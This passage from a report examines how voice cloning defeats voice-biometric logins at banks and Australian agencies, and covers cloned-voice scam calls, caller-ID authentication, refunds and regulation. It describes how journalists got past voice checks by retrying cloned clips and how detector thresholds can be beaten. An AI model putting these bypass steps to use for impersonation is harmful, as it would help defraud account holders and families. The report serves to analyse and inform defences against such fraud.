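4. The comparison produced a score. Under the settings in AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration*, the call centre chose a minimum between 0 and 100 and accepted callers who reached it.

Some institutions have the caller repeat a fixed phrase instead of listening to ordinary conversation. The British bank Lloyds needs at least three strong recordings of "My voice is my password" (Lloyds Bank, *Voice ID*). Callers to Centrelink, the Australian welfare service, say "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times (Services Australia, *Create your voiceprint*).

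The stored voiceprint is only as trustworthy as the check in step 1. If a customer has not yet enrolled, a thief who knows the customer's security answers could enrol his own voice in the customer's name.

A modern voiceprint is typically a list of a few hundred numbers. If a is the stored list and b the new one, a common measure of similarity is

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as arrows. It equals 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Suppliers convert a measure like this into their own score. Because of colds, background noise and different telephones, the same person never produces quite the same numbers twice, so the minimum score has to allow for some variation to avoid shutting out genuine customers. If it is too low, the system lets in other people with similar voices.

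A cloned voice does well on this test because the comparison measures only how close the new voiceprint is to the stored one, and a good clone reproduces the same features. Voice cloning can also use the same kind of voiceprint that identifies speakers. In a method that Google researchers published in 2018, a network trained to recognise speakers turned a short sample into a voiceprint, and a second network generated speech to match it.

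The defence against this is spoofing detection, which checks for signs that the sound came from a loudspeaker or a speech program. It produces a second score, which AWS calls *VoiceSpoofingRisk* and also measures from 0 to 100. A careful call centre accepts a caller only if the similarity is high enough and the spoofing risk low enough. Voice ID gave call centres the second score only if they had switched on fraud detection, so with authentication alone it did not check for clones. Ordinary phone lines also make detection harder, because they carry only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz and lose much of the detail that could reveal a synthetic voice.

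### From a conference stage to a free website

In November 2016 the software company Adobe demonstrated VoCo, a program that could generate new words in a person's voice from about 20 minutes of sample speech, but never released it. The Canadian start-up Lyrebird published voice imitations of well-known politicians in April 2017. A month later its co-founder Jose Sotelo told the BBC (2017) that cloning a voice from a few minutes of speech had "implications" for voice identification, and that this was one reason the company had not yet released the tool to the public. In 2018 researchers at the Chinese company Baidu cloned voices from a few short recordings, and Google's method needed about five seconds of speech.

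In mid-2019 Corentin Jemine, a student in Belgium, published free code for his own version of Google's method. Running it required some programming skill, and the results were rough. Descript, which bought Lyrebird that September, sold voice cloning to podcasters but only let them copy their own voices. In January 2023 the company ElevenLabs opened a website where anyone could upload a recording and type what the voice should say. Within days, people were using it to make fake recordings of celebrities giving racist speeches.

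January 2023 is the best choice of availability date. L was a little over six years counting from Adobe's demonstration, and about four and a half counting from Google's paper, which came closer to what a thief would need. L could be as short as a year if the 2019 code counts as usable enough, but nobody seems to have shown that the code could fool a bank.

Institutions enrolled millions of people during those years. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) began in 2014, before any of these demonstrations. It hoped to curb identity theft and replace security questions (Biometric Update, *More than 30,000 Australians registered voiceprints with ATO in biometric authentication rollout*). By February 2018 it had 3.4 million voiceprints and was saving 48 seconds per inquiry (Biometric Update, *Australian Tax Office has collected 3.4 million voiceprints as government embraces biometrics*). HSBC introduced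 its Voice ID in Britain in 2016, and a year later the system had half a million users (IBTimes UK, *HSBC voice recognition security system duped by customer's twin brother*). Lloyds followed in 2018, months after Lyrebird's imitations became public.

Voiceprint enrolment kept growing after the free code appeared. Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, had 1.2 million voiceprints in March 2020 (iTnews, *Services Australia's voice biometrics library passes 1.2 million*) and more than three times as many three years later. In May 2021, almost two years after Jemine's code became free to download, HSBC UK (2021) reported 2.8 million active users and 14,000 new enrolments a week. The bank said that fraudsters could steal or guess personal information "but they can't replicate someone's voice".

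### Journalists try it on their own accounts

In the first well-known break-in, a person imitated the customer's voice without using software. In May 2017 the BBC reporter Dan Simmons opened an HSBC account and enrolled his voice, and his non-identical twin, Joe, then phoned the bank and imitated him. Joe failed seven times and got in on the eighth attempt. He could see balances and recent transactions, and the system gave him the option to move money between accounts, but not to withdraw it. Another member of the BBC's team deliberately failed 20 times in 12 minutes, and HSBC's system still allowed another attempt.

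Unlimited attempts help an impostor as much as they help a program facing a CAPTCHA, as long as the attempts differ. A recording that fails once will probably fail again, but a person with cloning software can change the clip. HSBC said it would review the system's sensitivity. It added that twins have similar voiceprints and that Voice ID had proved more secure than PINs and passwords. Vladimiro Sassone, a security professor at the University of Southampton, told the BBC that the bank should raise an alert if anyone made more than two attempts. He also pointed out that customers cannot change a stolen voice as they would a stolen password.

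In *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* (Vice, 2023), the reporter Joseph Cox describes using an AI clone of his voice to get into his own Lloyds account in February 2023. Most of the cloning services he tried first had trouble with his British accent. He recorded himself reading European data-protection law aloud for about five minutes and uploaded the recording to ElevenLabs, which cloned his voice for free. He then phoned Lloyds, entered his date of birth, and played a clip of the clone saying "My voice is my password" when the bank's system asked for the phrase. The system rejected the clone several times. Cox had the program read a longer text so that the rhythm sounded more natural, and the new clip gave him access to his balance and a list of transactions.

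Lloyds replied that it knew about synthetic voices and was deploying countermeasures, but had not seen anyone use them to defraud its customers. It said Voice ID was optional, safer than security questions, and one part of a "layered approach".

Three weeks later Nick Evershed of Guardian Australia used a clone of his voice, made from four minutes of audio, to get into his own Centrelink account. He also needed his customer reference number, which is not public but appears on letters from the agency. YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition* says a caller with access to an account can see payment records and bank details and order replacement concession cards. By then 3.8 million Centrelink customers and more than 7.1 million at the tax office had used or registered voiceprints. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* reports that 56,000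 calls each workday relied on voice verification. Evershed tested only Centrelink, but both agencies used software from Nuance, which Microsoft owns.

Hank Jongen of Services Australia called voice recognition "highly secure" and said the agency applied extra checks when it noticed unusual behaviour. Nuance claimed it could detect synthetic voices with 86 to 99% accuracy, according to Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*. If that means 86 to 99 of every hundred clones fail, a thief with five different clips would get at least one past the detector between 5% and 53% of the time. A stricter detector would stop more clones but also flag more genuine callers. At Centrelink, wrongly flagging 1% of genuine callers would mean questioning 560 extra people every workday.

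These tests probably make an attack look somewhat easier than it is. Each journalist had clean recordings of his own voice, knew his own details, and owned the account. As Biometric Update notes, a check on the caller's location might stop many frauds but not a test run by the account holder. A thief calling from an unfamiliar number in another country could meet obstacles that Cox and Evershed did not. But both men were reporters, not professional criminals, and they got in with free tools and a little patience.

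### The Senate's letters and OpenAI's advice

On 28 April 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that one of its journalists had used ElevenLabs to fool her bank's voice check for credit cards. On 4 May Sherrod Brown, chairman of the US Senate's banking committee, wrote to JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley, Charles Schwab and TD Bank (Biometric Update, *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics*). He asked TD Bank when it had introduced voice logins, what callers could reach once they had passed, how often it reviewed the system and what it was doing about AI in particular, and he gave it two weeks to reply (Senate Banking Committee, 2023).

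In July, Brown and three other senators summarized the replies in a letter to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises how US banks treat their customers. They wrote that the banks had no "uniform and robust approach" to detecting and preventing such threats. The Senate Banking Committee letter does not break down the replies by bank, so it is unclear whether any given bank used voice alone or also required a code. The senators asked the bureau to review the risk as soon as it could. The bureau had already told Vice that firms were "on notice" about shoddy data security, but neither that statement nor the senators' request required any bank to change its login.

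OpenAI gave more specific advice a year later. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, published on 29 March 2024, recommended phasing out voice-based authentication for bank accounts and other sensitive information. It also described Voice Engine, a model that could copy a speaker's voice from a single 15-second sample. OpenAI had built the model in late 2022 and was letting only a small group of partners make custom voices with it, on condition that the original speakers agreed.

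OpenAI's June follow-up, *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), explained why such a short sample was enough. The model had already learned from many recordings and transcripts how different kinds of speakers pronounce a text, so it needed no further training to imitate a new speaker. It started from random noise and removed the noise step by step until the result resembled how the person in the sample would say the words.

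By this time ElevenLabs had been open to the public for more than a year, so holding Voice Engine back did little to delay voice cloning in general. OpenAI did warn governments before the public, showing senior policymakers the technology from the summer of 2023. That gave them the kind of early notice Helen Toner has in mind when she writes about an adaptation buffer. But banks had already run out of time to adapt, as Cox had shown.

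Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference in Washington in July 2025 that he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authority to move large sums. He said AI had completely defeated this kind of check. Public tests don't fully support that claim, because voice clones sometimes failed in them. Altman also has an interest in the matter, as a co-founder of the iris-scanning project World. But independent specialists have given the same advice. Rachel Tobac, who runs the security firm SocialProof, told Vice in 2023 that organisations should switch to multi-factor authentication as soon as possible.

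### Who kept voice logins

The institutions in the British and Australian tests have largely ignored this advice. In late 2026 Lloyds was still offering Voice ID and telling customers that "only you" can get into the account with your voice. It advises people who speak through a synthesiser not to enrol, because some machines share the same voice, and promises never to phone customers and ask them to repeat the passphrase. That promise helps protect customers from a thief who wants to record the passphrase, but someone with a voice clone can generate the phrase from any other recording of the customer.

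HSBC's telephone brand first direct was still relying on Voice ID in early 2026, according to a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British banks and their customers. A customer had failed the check and blamed his regional accent. The ombudsman rejected his complaint nearly three years after Cox's test, partly on the grounds that Voice ID "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN". She was judging whether first direct had treated this one customer fairly, and she also had a confidential explanation from the bank.

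On 9 November 2026, Services Australia updated its instructions for creating a voiceprint. The agency says the system can tell if a caller is pretending to be someone else or playing a recording, which is almost word for word what it said when Evershed got in. Customers who enrol no longer need a PIN or security questions. The ATO's *Privacy notice* (2026), published on 23 January, also describes how the office enrols and checks voiceprints.

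Any of the four institutions could still have installed a newer detector without customers noticing, in which case outsiders cannot tell when the defence began. Lloyds had said it was adding countermeasures, and a bank has good reasons not to describe them. Repeating the 2023 tests on the same systems would be an easy way to find out, but nobody appears to have done so publicly.

Britain's tax authority made the largest known deletion of voiceprints in 2019, erasing about five million because the data-protection regulator had found that it had not properly asked for people's consent. The 2022 US lawsuits that Vice mentions also concerned privacy, not weak security.

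### Why Amazon, Google and Microsoft pulled back

Several companies that sold the technology have left the market. AWS stopped accepting new Voice ID customers on 20 May 2025 and ended the service a year later. In its notice, AWS wrote only that it decided this "after careful consideration". Closing the service hardly counts as a defence, because AWS recommended a rival, Pindrop, and offered to help customers transfer their enrolled callers. A company that followed this advice would still have a voice login, presumably with better spoofing detection. If the closure did count, R would be +40 months for the call centres that used Voice ID.

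Google had launched Speaker ID to replace what Google Cloud called "tedious and circuitous" authentication. *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that Google removed all references to the product from its website in July 2025. Mitchell interviewed Matt Smallman, a consultant in the field, who thinks the two companies had sold "good enough" products cheaply without ever meeting the needs of large banks. In his view, these products were already doing badly, and voice cloning may have made them easier to give up because the risk to the companies' reputations grew as synthetic speech became harder to detect.

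Smallman says the products lacked the fraud watchlists and synthetic-speech detection that top banks need. AWS's documentation lists both, so he may mean that they were not good enough. In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, another consultant, Simon Marchand, does not mention cloning and blames the end of Voice ID, after less than five years, on Amazon's lack of expertise and investment.

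Microsoft bought Nuance in 2022, when Nuance had 80 to 90% of the market. Smallman told Mitchell that Nuance's voice login, Gatekeeper, had not officially been on sale since July 2024, but customers were still buying it and Microsoft had set no end date. Microsoft also planned to retire Azure Speaker Recognition, a separate tool for programmers, on 30 September 2025, as Karyna and Bedhiafi (2025) discussed on Microsoft's support forum.

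Microsoft then announced a new voice login in August 2026. *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) gives 15 September as the general release date, and another Microsoft notice gives 31 August as the date for a public preview. The product can combine the voiceprint with a one-time password and security questions, though both are optional. Microsoft would be unlikely to build another voice login if it believed voice cloning had made them unworkable, so its earlier retreat probably had more to do with reorganising its products.

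Microsoft is also among the companies making synthetic speech easier to get. In April 2026, Biometric Update's *Voice AI expands attack surface for speaker biometrics as APIs proliferate* listed it with xAI, ElevenLabs and OpenAI, all of which let programmers add generated voices to their own software.

### The case for keeping them

HSBC has published the strongest figures in favour of voice logins. In May 2021 it said that Voice ID had prevented almost £249 million of attempted fraud in a year and that attempted telephone fraud had halved. It also said that the system had identified more than 43,000 fraudulent calls and protected £981 million since its launch.

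HSBC's savings figure comes to about £23,000 per call, which looks more like the money in the accounts than the amount thieves would have taken. The halving is also hard to attribute to voice recognition. HSBC describes it in one place as a fall in attempted fraud and in another as a fall in reported fraud, and it happened during the pandemic, when many customers moved from phone calls to the website and app. But 43,000 calls is a large number, and even if the true savings were a tenth of HSBC's figure, the system would have stopped a lot of theft.

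Some of that success came from recognising criminals' voices. HSBC keeps a library of known fraudsters' voiceprints and compares new callers with it, so it can recognise someone who calls about 50 different accounts. Voice cloning weakens this defence too, because the fraudster no longer speaks in his own voice.

Banks also argue that security questions are worse. Data breaches have exposed millions of dates of birth and addresses, and a caller pretending to be from the bank can talk customers into revealing the rest. Smallman thinks such trickery threatens knowledge-based checks far more than voice checks. A bank that dropped Voice ID and went back to security questions might well lose more money.

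Lloyds and first direct ask questions instead when the voice check fails, so a thief needs only a cloned voice or the right answers. Suppose a clone passes 30% of the time and a thief can answer the questions 20% of the time, independently. If the bank requires both checks, he gets in 6% of the time (0.3 × 0.2). If either one is enough, he gets in 44% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.8), compared with 20% if the bank used only questions. Adding a voiceprint can therefore make an account less safe if it is an alternative to the questions, but not if the bank requires both and relaxes nothing else.

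The phrase "layered approach" is not reassuring without details of the layers. To get his balance from Lloyds in 2023, Cox needed his account details, his date of birth and a voice that matched his, and only the voice was difficult to look up. Lloyds may have had stricter checks on transfers to a new payee, which he did not try. Better layers exist, such as asking the customer to approve the call in the bank's app. Smallman would prefer telephone companies to tell banks which device a call really comes from, which they mostly do not do. Customers who phone because they have no smartphone cannot use an app, and for them a voiceprint plus a question may be the best practical choice.

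### Thefts through cloned voiceprints

Documented losses are scarce. Lloyds said in February 2023 that it knew of none among its customers, and Vice itself thought such fraud was probably rare. CX Today's *OpenAI Warns Businesses to Phase Out Voice-Based Authentication* reported a year later that Pindrop had found criminals using synthetic voices to get through automated phone checks and change customers' email and home addresses, after which they could intercept one-time passwords. Pindrop sells software to detect such calls, so it benefits from the alarm, but it also sees more of them than most. Its finding describes preparations for theft and does not include a total for the money lost.

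The lack of cases is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a clone succeeds, the bank's records show the real customer passing the voice check, and the customer may have trouble proving otherwise. Sassone raised this problem in 2017, asking how people could show they had not made the call if the bank insisted its system was perfect. Banks also have little reason to publish the cases they find.

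Thieves might not bother, though, because they need a recording of each victim, an account number and a date of birth, and may see only a list of transactions once they get in. Lloyds argued that other methods are more attractive to criminals, which seems right for most customers. Public figures are more exposed because hours of their speech are online. For everyone else, a thief may find it simpler to play the cloned voice to a relative, who has no stored voiceprint to compare it with.

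## Scam calls with cloned voices

In a typical family-emergency scam, someone who sounds like a grandchild says he has crashed a car or is under arrest. Another caller, posing as a lawyer or police officer, demands bail money at once and tells the victim not to talk to the rest of the family. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) points out that this "granny scam" is older than voice cloning. Scammers used to cry, mumble or blame a bad line, and let the victim guess which grandchild was calling. Cloning tools make the voice more convincing and can also imitate a boss or a president.

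### Well-known cases and the evidence for AI

In March 2019 the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 (about $240,000) to Hungary after a phone call from someone he believed was his boss, the head of the German parent company. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Brookman, 2025), Senate testimony for the non-profit product tester Consumer Reports, lists this among frauds committed with AI voice tools. The evidence that the thieves used AI is thin. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, concluded that they had used software, mainly because the victim had recognised his boss's slight German accent and manner of speaking. Nobody published a recording, identified the program or caught the thieves, so they may have used a good human mimic. The theft also happened a few months before Corentin Jemine published his free cloning code, when few people could have made a convincing clone.

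The engineering firm Arup lost $25.6 million in January 2024, according to Senate testimony by a lawyer who used to advise the US Department of Homeland Security (Ferraro 2026). An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in London, and suspected a trick. The employee stopped worrying after joining a video call with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues, and sent the money in fifteen transactions.

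Arup confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images. Hong Kong police thought the criminals had made the video beforehand from recordings of the real people, because the figures on the screen gave orders but hardly interacted with the employee. If so, the fraud did not need live face and voice swapping, which was harder to do well at the time. *The voice fraud threat to banking* (Goldstein and Sattar, 2026) appears to describe the same case, but as a call in which only the finance chief's voice was fake. It leaves out the video that overcame the employee's doubts.

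The best-documented use of voice cloning is a robocall (an automatically dialled recording) that thousands of New Hampshire voters received on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. A voice like Joe Biden's told them to save their votes for November. The security firm Pindrop traced the audio to ElevenLabs' software within days. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted ordering the call, and the magician who made the recording for him said it took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar.

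Calls to families leave much less evidence. The earliest that Ferraro knows of came in February 2020, when a Pennsylvania lawyer nearly wired $9,000 in bail money for his "son" and stopped only because his real son phoned. Consumer Reports has collected similar accounts from its members, including one from a grandmother who thought the voice was exactly right but noticed that the caller used the wrong name for her. Retirement Living reports that witnesses at a Senate hearing in July 2026 described a fake kidnapping call with a cloned voice. Most of these people had no way to find out how the caller had produced the convincing voice, and frightened grandparents mistook strangers for their grandchildren before cloning existed.

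### Official losses

The FBI publishes each year's fraud losses the following spring, so 2025 is the latest full year available. It is also the first year for which the FBI counted AI-related fraud separately. PPC Land reports $893 million in AI-related losses across 22,364 complaints, about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing and 2% of all complaints. The table combines overall losses from IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, with AI-related losses from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* and SecureWorld's *FBI*.

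| Type of fraud, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses linked to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier) | $3 billion | over $30 million |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million |
| Relatives in distress, with a cloned voice | not among the ten largest types | over $5 million |

Scam calls that clone a relative's voice therefore account for less than 1% of the $893 million in AI-related losses. A single fraud the size of the one against Arup would be five times as large as the losses from these calls. AARP reports that older adults lost $352 million of the total. Presumably, most of that went to fake investments.

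The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, keeps a separate count that partly overlaps with the FBI's. People reported losing about $16 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2025, about 25% more than in 2024. Imposter scams accounted for $3.5 billion of this, in more than a million reports (FTC, 2026). *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year* (Agostino, 2026) attributes $1 billion of the imposter losses to people posing as businesses, often banks, and $920 million to people posing as government agencies. Many of these scams are text messages about unpaid road tolls and don't involve a voice.

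Both agencies sort complaints by the story the criminal told, such as a romance or a tax debt, not by the tools used. The FBI linked a complaint to AI only if the victim mentioned AI. Victims often can't tell whether AI was used, and few record their calls, so the bureau warns that its figure may be too low. The figure probably also includes some complaints that didn't involve AI, since a victim who has read about voice cloning may blame it for an ordinary impersonation.

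Surveys by companies that sell call protection give much higher numbers. Ferraro cites one by the firm Hiya, in which 26% of people in Britain said they had received a call with a cloned voice in the past year, and 35% of those said they had lost money. That would mean 9% of the population, or roughly five million adults, lost money to voice clones in one year. In 2024, British banks recorded fewer than 200,000 cases of customers being tricked by any method into sending a payment. Many victims never tell their bank, and some lose money through their cards instead, but this seems unlikely to explain a 25-fold difference, and it is more likely that many respondents were guessing.

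### Safeguards in cloning products

ElevenLabs responded within days when people used its new website to fake racist speeches by celebrities. It announced on 30 and 31 January 2023 that it would restrict cloning to paying customers, because nearly all the abusive clips had come from free, anonymous accounts. It also promised a tool to recognise audio made with its software, and released one that June. The restriction may not have taken effect immediately, since Joseph Cox apparently still got a free clone in February for his test of Lloyds.

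A payment leaves a record of who made a clone but does little to prevent cloning. A year later, Kramer's magician still made the Biden recording on ElevenLabs, and the company then suspended the account. ElevenLabs also began blocking the voices of some politicians. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), it was the only tool tested that refused to clone politicians from the US and Britain, though it still cloned major politicians from the European Union. Speechify and PlayHT produced convincing clones in all 40 of their test runs. Biometric Update reported that by 2025 ElevenLabs's list of blocked voices covered hundreds of public figures. Such a list protects voters from a fake president, but it doesn't cover the private people whom scammers imitate, such as a victim's grandson.

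A consent check could protect private people as well. *Voice Cloning with Consent*, from the AI model host Hugging Face, describes a program that shows the speaker a new sentence agreeing to the cloning. The speaker has to read it aloud into a microphone, and the program creates the clone only if the recording matches. An old clip from social media will not contain that sentence, but Hugging Face concedes that someone could generate it with another cloning program.

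In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* tested how six products handled consent. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo let them do it after they ticked a box saying they had the right to. Resemble AI and Descript asked for a spoken statement. According to NBC Miami, the researchers easily got around Resemble AI's check, and only Descript's was somewhat effective. Resemble AI charged $1 and ElevenLabs $5, and the other four were free. In 2024, Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* had reported that most of eight tools made little or no effort to check for consent.

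Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, have since retested one of the six products, Speechify, for the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), dated 27 July. Speechify now displayed a script for the speaker to read, but the students could still clone the voices of people who had not agreed. They got it to repeat the New Hampshire message in a cloned Biden voice and to voice a plea to a grandmother for bail money. The complaint asks the FTC and state attorneys general to act against Speechify, so it presents one side of the case, and no regulator has ruled on it. It does not cover whether the other three weak products have improved.

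Better checks at these companies would deter casual misuse and help investigators trace other misuse, but they would not affect anyone who runs a free cloning program on a home computer.

### The robocall ruling and the impersonation rule

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, responded to the Biden robocall in 18 days. On 8 February 2024, it ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. That law requires the consent of the person called, with some exceptions, and lets recipients sue for at least $500 per illegal call. The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC could move this fast because it was interpreting an existing law and had begun an inquiry into AI and phone calls the previous November. The response delay R is +13 months, counted from January 2023, when cheap cloning became available.

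The ruling may have added little. The 1991 law also covers "prerecorded" voices, and the Biden message was a recording, so the law arguably applied already. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million that September under a different law, which bans displaying a false number to deceive. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. The ruling gives state attorneys general a clearer basis for suing companies that make mass calls with AI voices, but it is unlikely to deter criminals abroad who are already committing fraud.

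The FTC announced a prize contest, the Voice Cloning Challenge, in November 2023 and chose the winners in April 2024. Three teams shared $35,000. One proposed adding small distortions to people's recordings so that cloning programs would copy them badly. Another designed a microphone that detects whether a living person is speaking and marks the recording accordingly, and the third worked on software to recognise synthetic speech. These were research ideas, so the contest does not provide a date when a defence came into use. Goldstein and Sattar, who work for a company that sells fraud detection to banks, write that many detectors are less accurate with background noise and compressed audio.

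The FTC's rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies took effect in April 2024 (R is +15 months). It makes it easier for the commission to seek refunds and fines in court, but it does not cover the impersonation of individuals, such as a grandson. In February 2024 the FTC had proposed extending the rule to cover this, and to cover companies that supply the tools for impersonation when they have reason to know of the illegal use. Ferraro still described the extension to individuals as a proposal in July 2026. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* asked the commission to resume work on the extension. The FTC seems to have become less willing to hold toolmakers responsible. In December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, a company whose AI product wrote fake customer reviews.

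### Caller-ID authentication

A scammer often makes the victim's phone display a trusted number, such as the bank's. US phone companies have a system against this called STIR/SHAKEN, which works as follows:

1. The company where the call starts attaches a digital signature and a grade. It should give an A only if it knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number. A B means that it knows the customer but has not verified the number, and a C means that it knows only where the call entered its network.
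2. The signature travels with the call, so that nobody can alter the number on the way without the change being detectable.
3. The company at the other end checks the signature, and can mark the call as verified, label it as suspicious or block it.

Large companies had to use the system from 30 June 2021, which gives an R of −19 months. The system was ready before voice cloning became cheap because regulators were responding to robocalls, an older problem.

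The grades depend on the honesty and care of the phone company that assigns them. The Biden robocall displayed the number of a former state party official, yet Lingo Telecom gave the calls an A. Lingo paid $1 million in August 2024 to settle the FCC's case. Benda (2026), who testified to the Senate for the American Bankers Association, says that many calls with false numbers still get an A or a B. He describes a new phone company that was carrying 136 million calls a month within two months of opening, most of them apparently illegal. At two large banks, 40% of the calls that seemed to come from the banks' own numbers were fake. Parts of the older phone network also cannot carry the signature.

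Even perfect call authentication would verify only the phone number. A scammer with a cloned voice can call from a number he is entitled to use and claim to have lost his phone or borrowed a friend's. Benda's proposals include a database of who owns each number and a bond of up to $100,000 from phone companies in the FCC's robocall register. They would help much more against scammers who impersonate banks than against those who impersonate relatives.

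### Call-backs and payment holds

The simplest defence is to hang up and call the person back on a number already known to be theirs. A company can require this before any large or unusual payment, however senior the person asking. Such a rule would have stopped the 2019 theft if the director had followed it, and very likely the Arup theft too. Calling back doesn't depend on recognising a fake, so it keeps working as clones improve. Benda recommends that families also call back, and that they agree on a secret password. Since September 2021, most bank customers in Britain have been able to reach their bank by dialling 159. There are no good public figures on how many companies or families follow such advice.

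Banks can also intervene when the victim tries to pay. They look for unusual transfers and train staff to recognise customers acting under pressure. But criminals coach victims to lie about the purpose of a payment, and a convincing voice makes a warning easier to dismiss. One woman told Consumer Reports that a bank teller had said the call was a scam, but she did not believe it because she was sure she had heard her grandson's voice.

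A payment hold gives the customer time to discover the scam. Since 30 October 2024, British banks with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have been able to delay a payment until the fourth business day after the order, rather than having to complete it by the end of the next business day (R is +21 months). In *The AI Deception Machine*, Winters (2026) told the US Senate on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America that a House committee had approved the STOP Act, a bill on such holds, by 51 votes to 0. The committee vote did not make the bill law.

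Speed also matters after the payment. Winters cites an FBI team that can freeze about half the money at risk when a case reaches it quickly enough. Only 642 of the more than 201,000 fraud complaints from older people in 2025 reached the team's freezing process.

### Refunds in Britain and Australia

Britain went further and made banks pay for most of these losses. Under a rule that took effect on 7 October 2024, a customer tricked into making a bank transfer can claim up to £85,000. The customer's bank normally has to pay within five business days, and the bank that received the money covers half. Suppose a man sends £4,000 to an account that he thinks belongs to his daughter's lawyer. His bank may deduct an excess of up to £100. If it deducts the full £100, he gets back £3,900 and each bank pays £1,950. The bank can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, unless a vulnerability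 affected his ability to protect himself.

R is +21 months here as well, although the rule replaced a voluntary code from 2019 under which some victims already got refunds. The rule applies however the criminal deceived the customer, so nobody has to prove that a voice was synthetic. It covers only transfers between British accounts, and excludes cash, gift cards, cryptocurrency and payments abroad, such as the one a British employee wired to Hungary in 2019.

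The payments regulator reported that victims got back 86% of the money lost in scams covered by the rule during its first three months. The rule therefore works as a remedy, but it is less clear whether it also prevents fraud. Banks that have to reimburse victims should try harder to stop scams, and the number of cases did fall in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, but total losses rose by about 12%.

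Australia chose a different approach in its Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025. Banks, phone companies and online platforms will have to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, or face fines that can exceed A$50 million. Victims can get compensation from a company that failed in these duties, but have no automatic right to a refund. The duties apply to an industry only once the government has designated it, and in late 2025 the government was still consulting on how to do this. This report therefore does not count February 2025 as the date the defence took effect.

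### Who should bear the losses

US banks must generally refund electronic payments that a thief makes from a customer's account, but not those that a thief persuades the customer to make. A grandmother who wires bail money to a scammer has authorised the payment, so she usually bears the loss.

At the July 2026 hearing, Benda argued that the companies criminals use to reach their victims must share responsibility. By the time a bank sees the payment, he said, the criminal may have been talking to the customer for days or months. He cited a survey of 14 large banks in which cases of criminals posing as the bank rose 150% in a year, to an average of 26,196 per bank. Social media companies took almost two weeks on average to remove content that impersonated banks, and left more than a fifth of removal requests unanswered. An association of large banks surveyed its own members, so the results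 naturally draw attention to other industries' failures, but Lingo's role in the Biden robocall supports the general point. Benda's recommendations to Congress do not include refunds for tricked customers.

Winters and Benda both support a bill that would make platforms verify their advertisers, and both want banks to be able to hold suspicious payments. Benda asks for legal immunity for banks that do so in good faith, while Winters wants a decision on each held payment by the end of the next business day, so that customers don't lose access to their money for long. Winters would also require voice-cloning companies to check that people have consented to having their voices cloned.

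The larger disagreement is about refunds. Winters presents shared liability between the sending and receiving banks as a complement to holds, since refunds can repair losses that holds don't prevent. His argument is strongest for the receiving bank. Unlike the victim or the phone company, it can see that an account that normally receives a monthly salary has suddenly received $9,000 from a stranger and is sending it on. At present, it has little financial reason to look closely.

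Banks usually object that guaranteed refunds make customers careless and invite false claims. The first objection seems weak when scammers clone a relative's voice, because the victims are trying to help someone they love and are unlikely to take the risk just because they could get a refund. False claims are a more serious worry, since a customer could send money to an accomplice and blame a cloned voice on a call that nobody recorded. Britain lets banks refuse such claims, but the banks have to find the evidence. Refunds also make banks pay for calls that careless phone companies let through, unless the law lets banks recover part of the money from those companies, which the British rule does not.

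## Image forgery, platform rules and labels on AI images

Anyone who receives a forged picture can examine the file, whereas a phone call usually leaves no recording. Many pictures also pass through a few large websites, which can inspect them on upload. Defenders have therefore tried measures that would be difficult with phone calls. Platforms have banned or labelled manipulated pictures, researchers have written programs to recognise them, and AI companies have begun to mark the pictures their products make.

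### How forging a picture became easy

People retouched photographs by hand long before AI, but a convincing forgery took skill and hours of work. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), an early step towards automating forgery. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator makes pictures, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a picture came from the training set of real ones. Training adjusts the generator to increase the discriminator's mistakes and adjusts the discriminator to reduce them. In theory this ends when the generator's pictures have the same statistical properties as the real ones and the discriminator outputs ½ for every picture. The first GAN pictures were small and blurry, but by early 2019 a public website was showing a sharp portrait of a non-existent person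 each time someone loaded the page.

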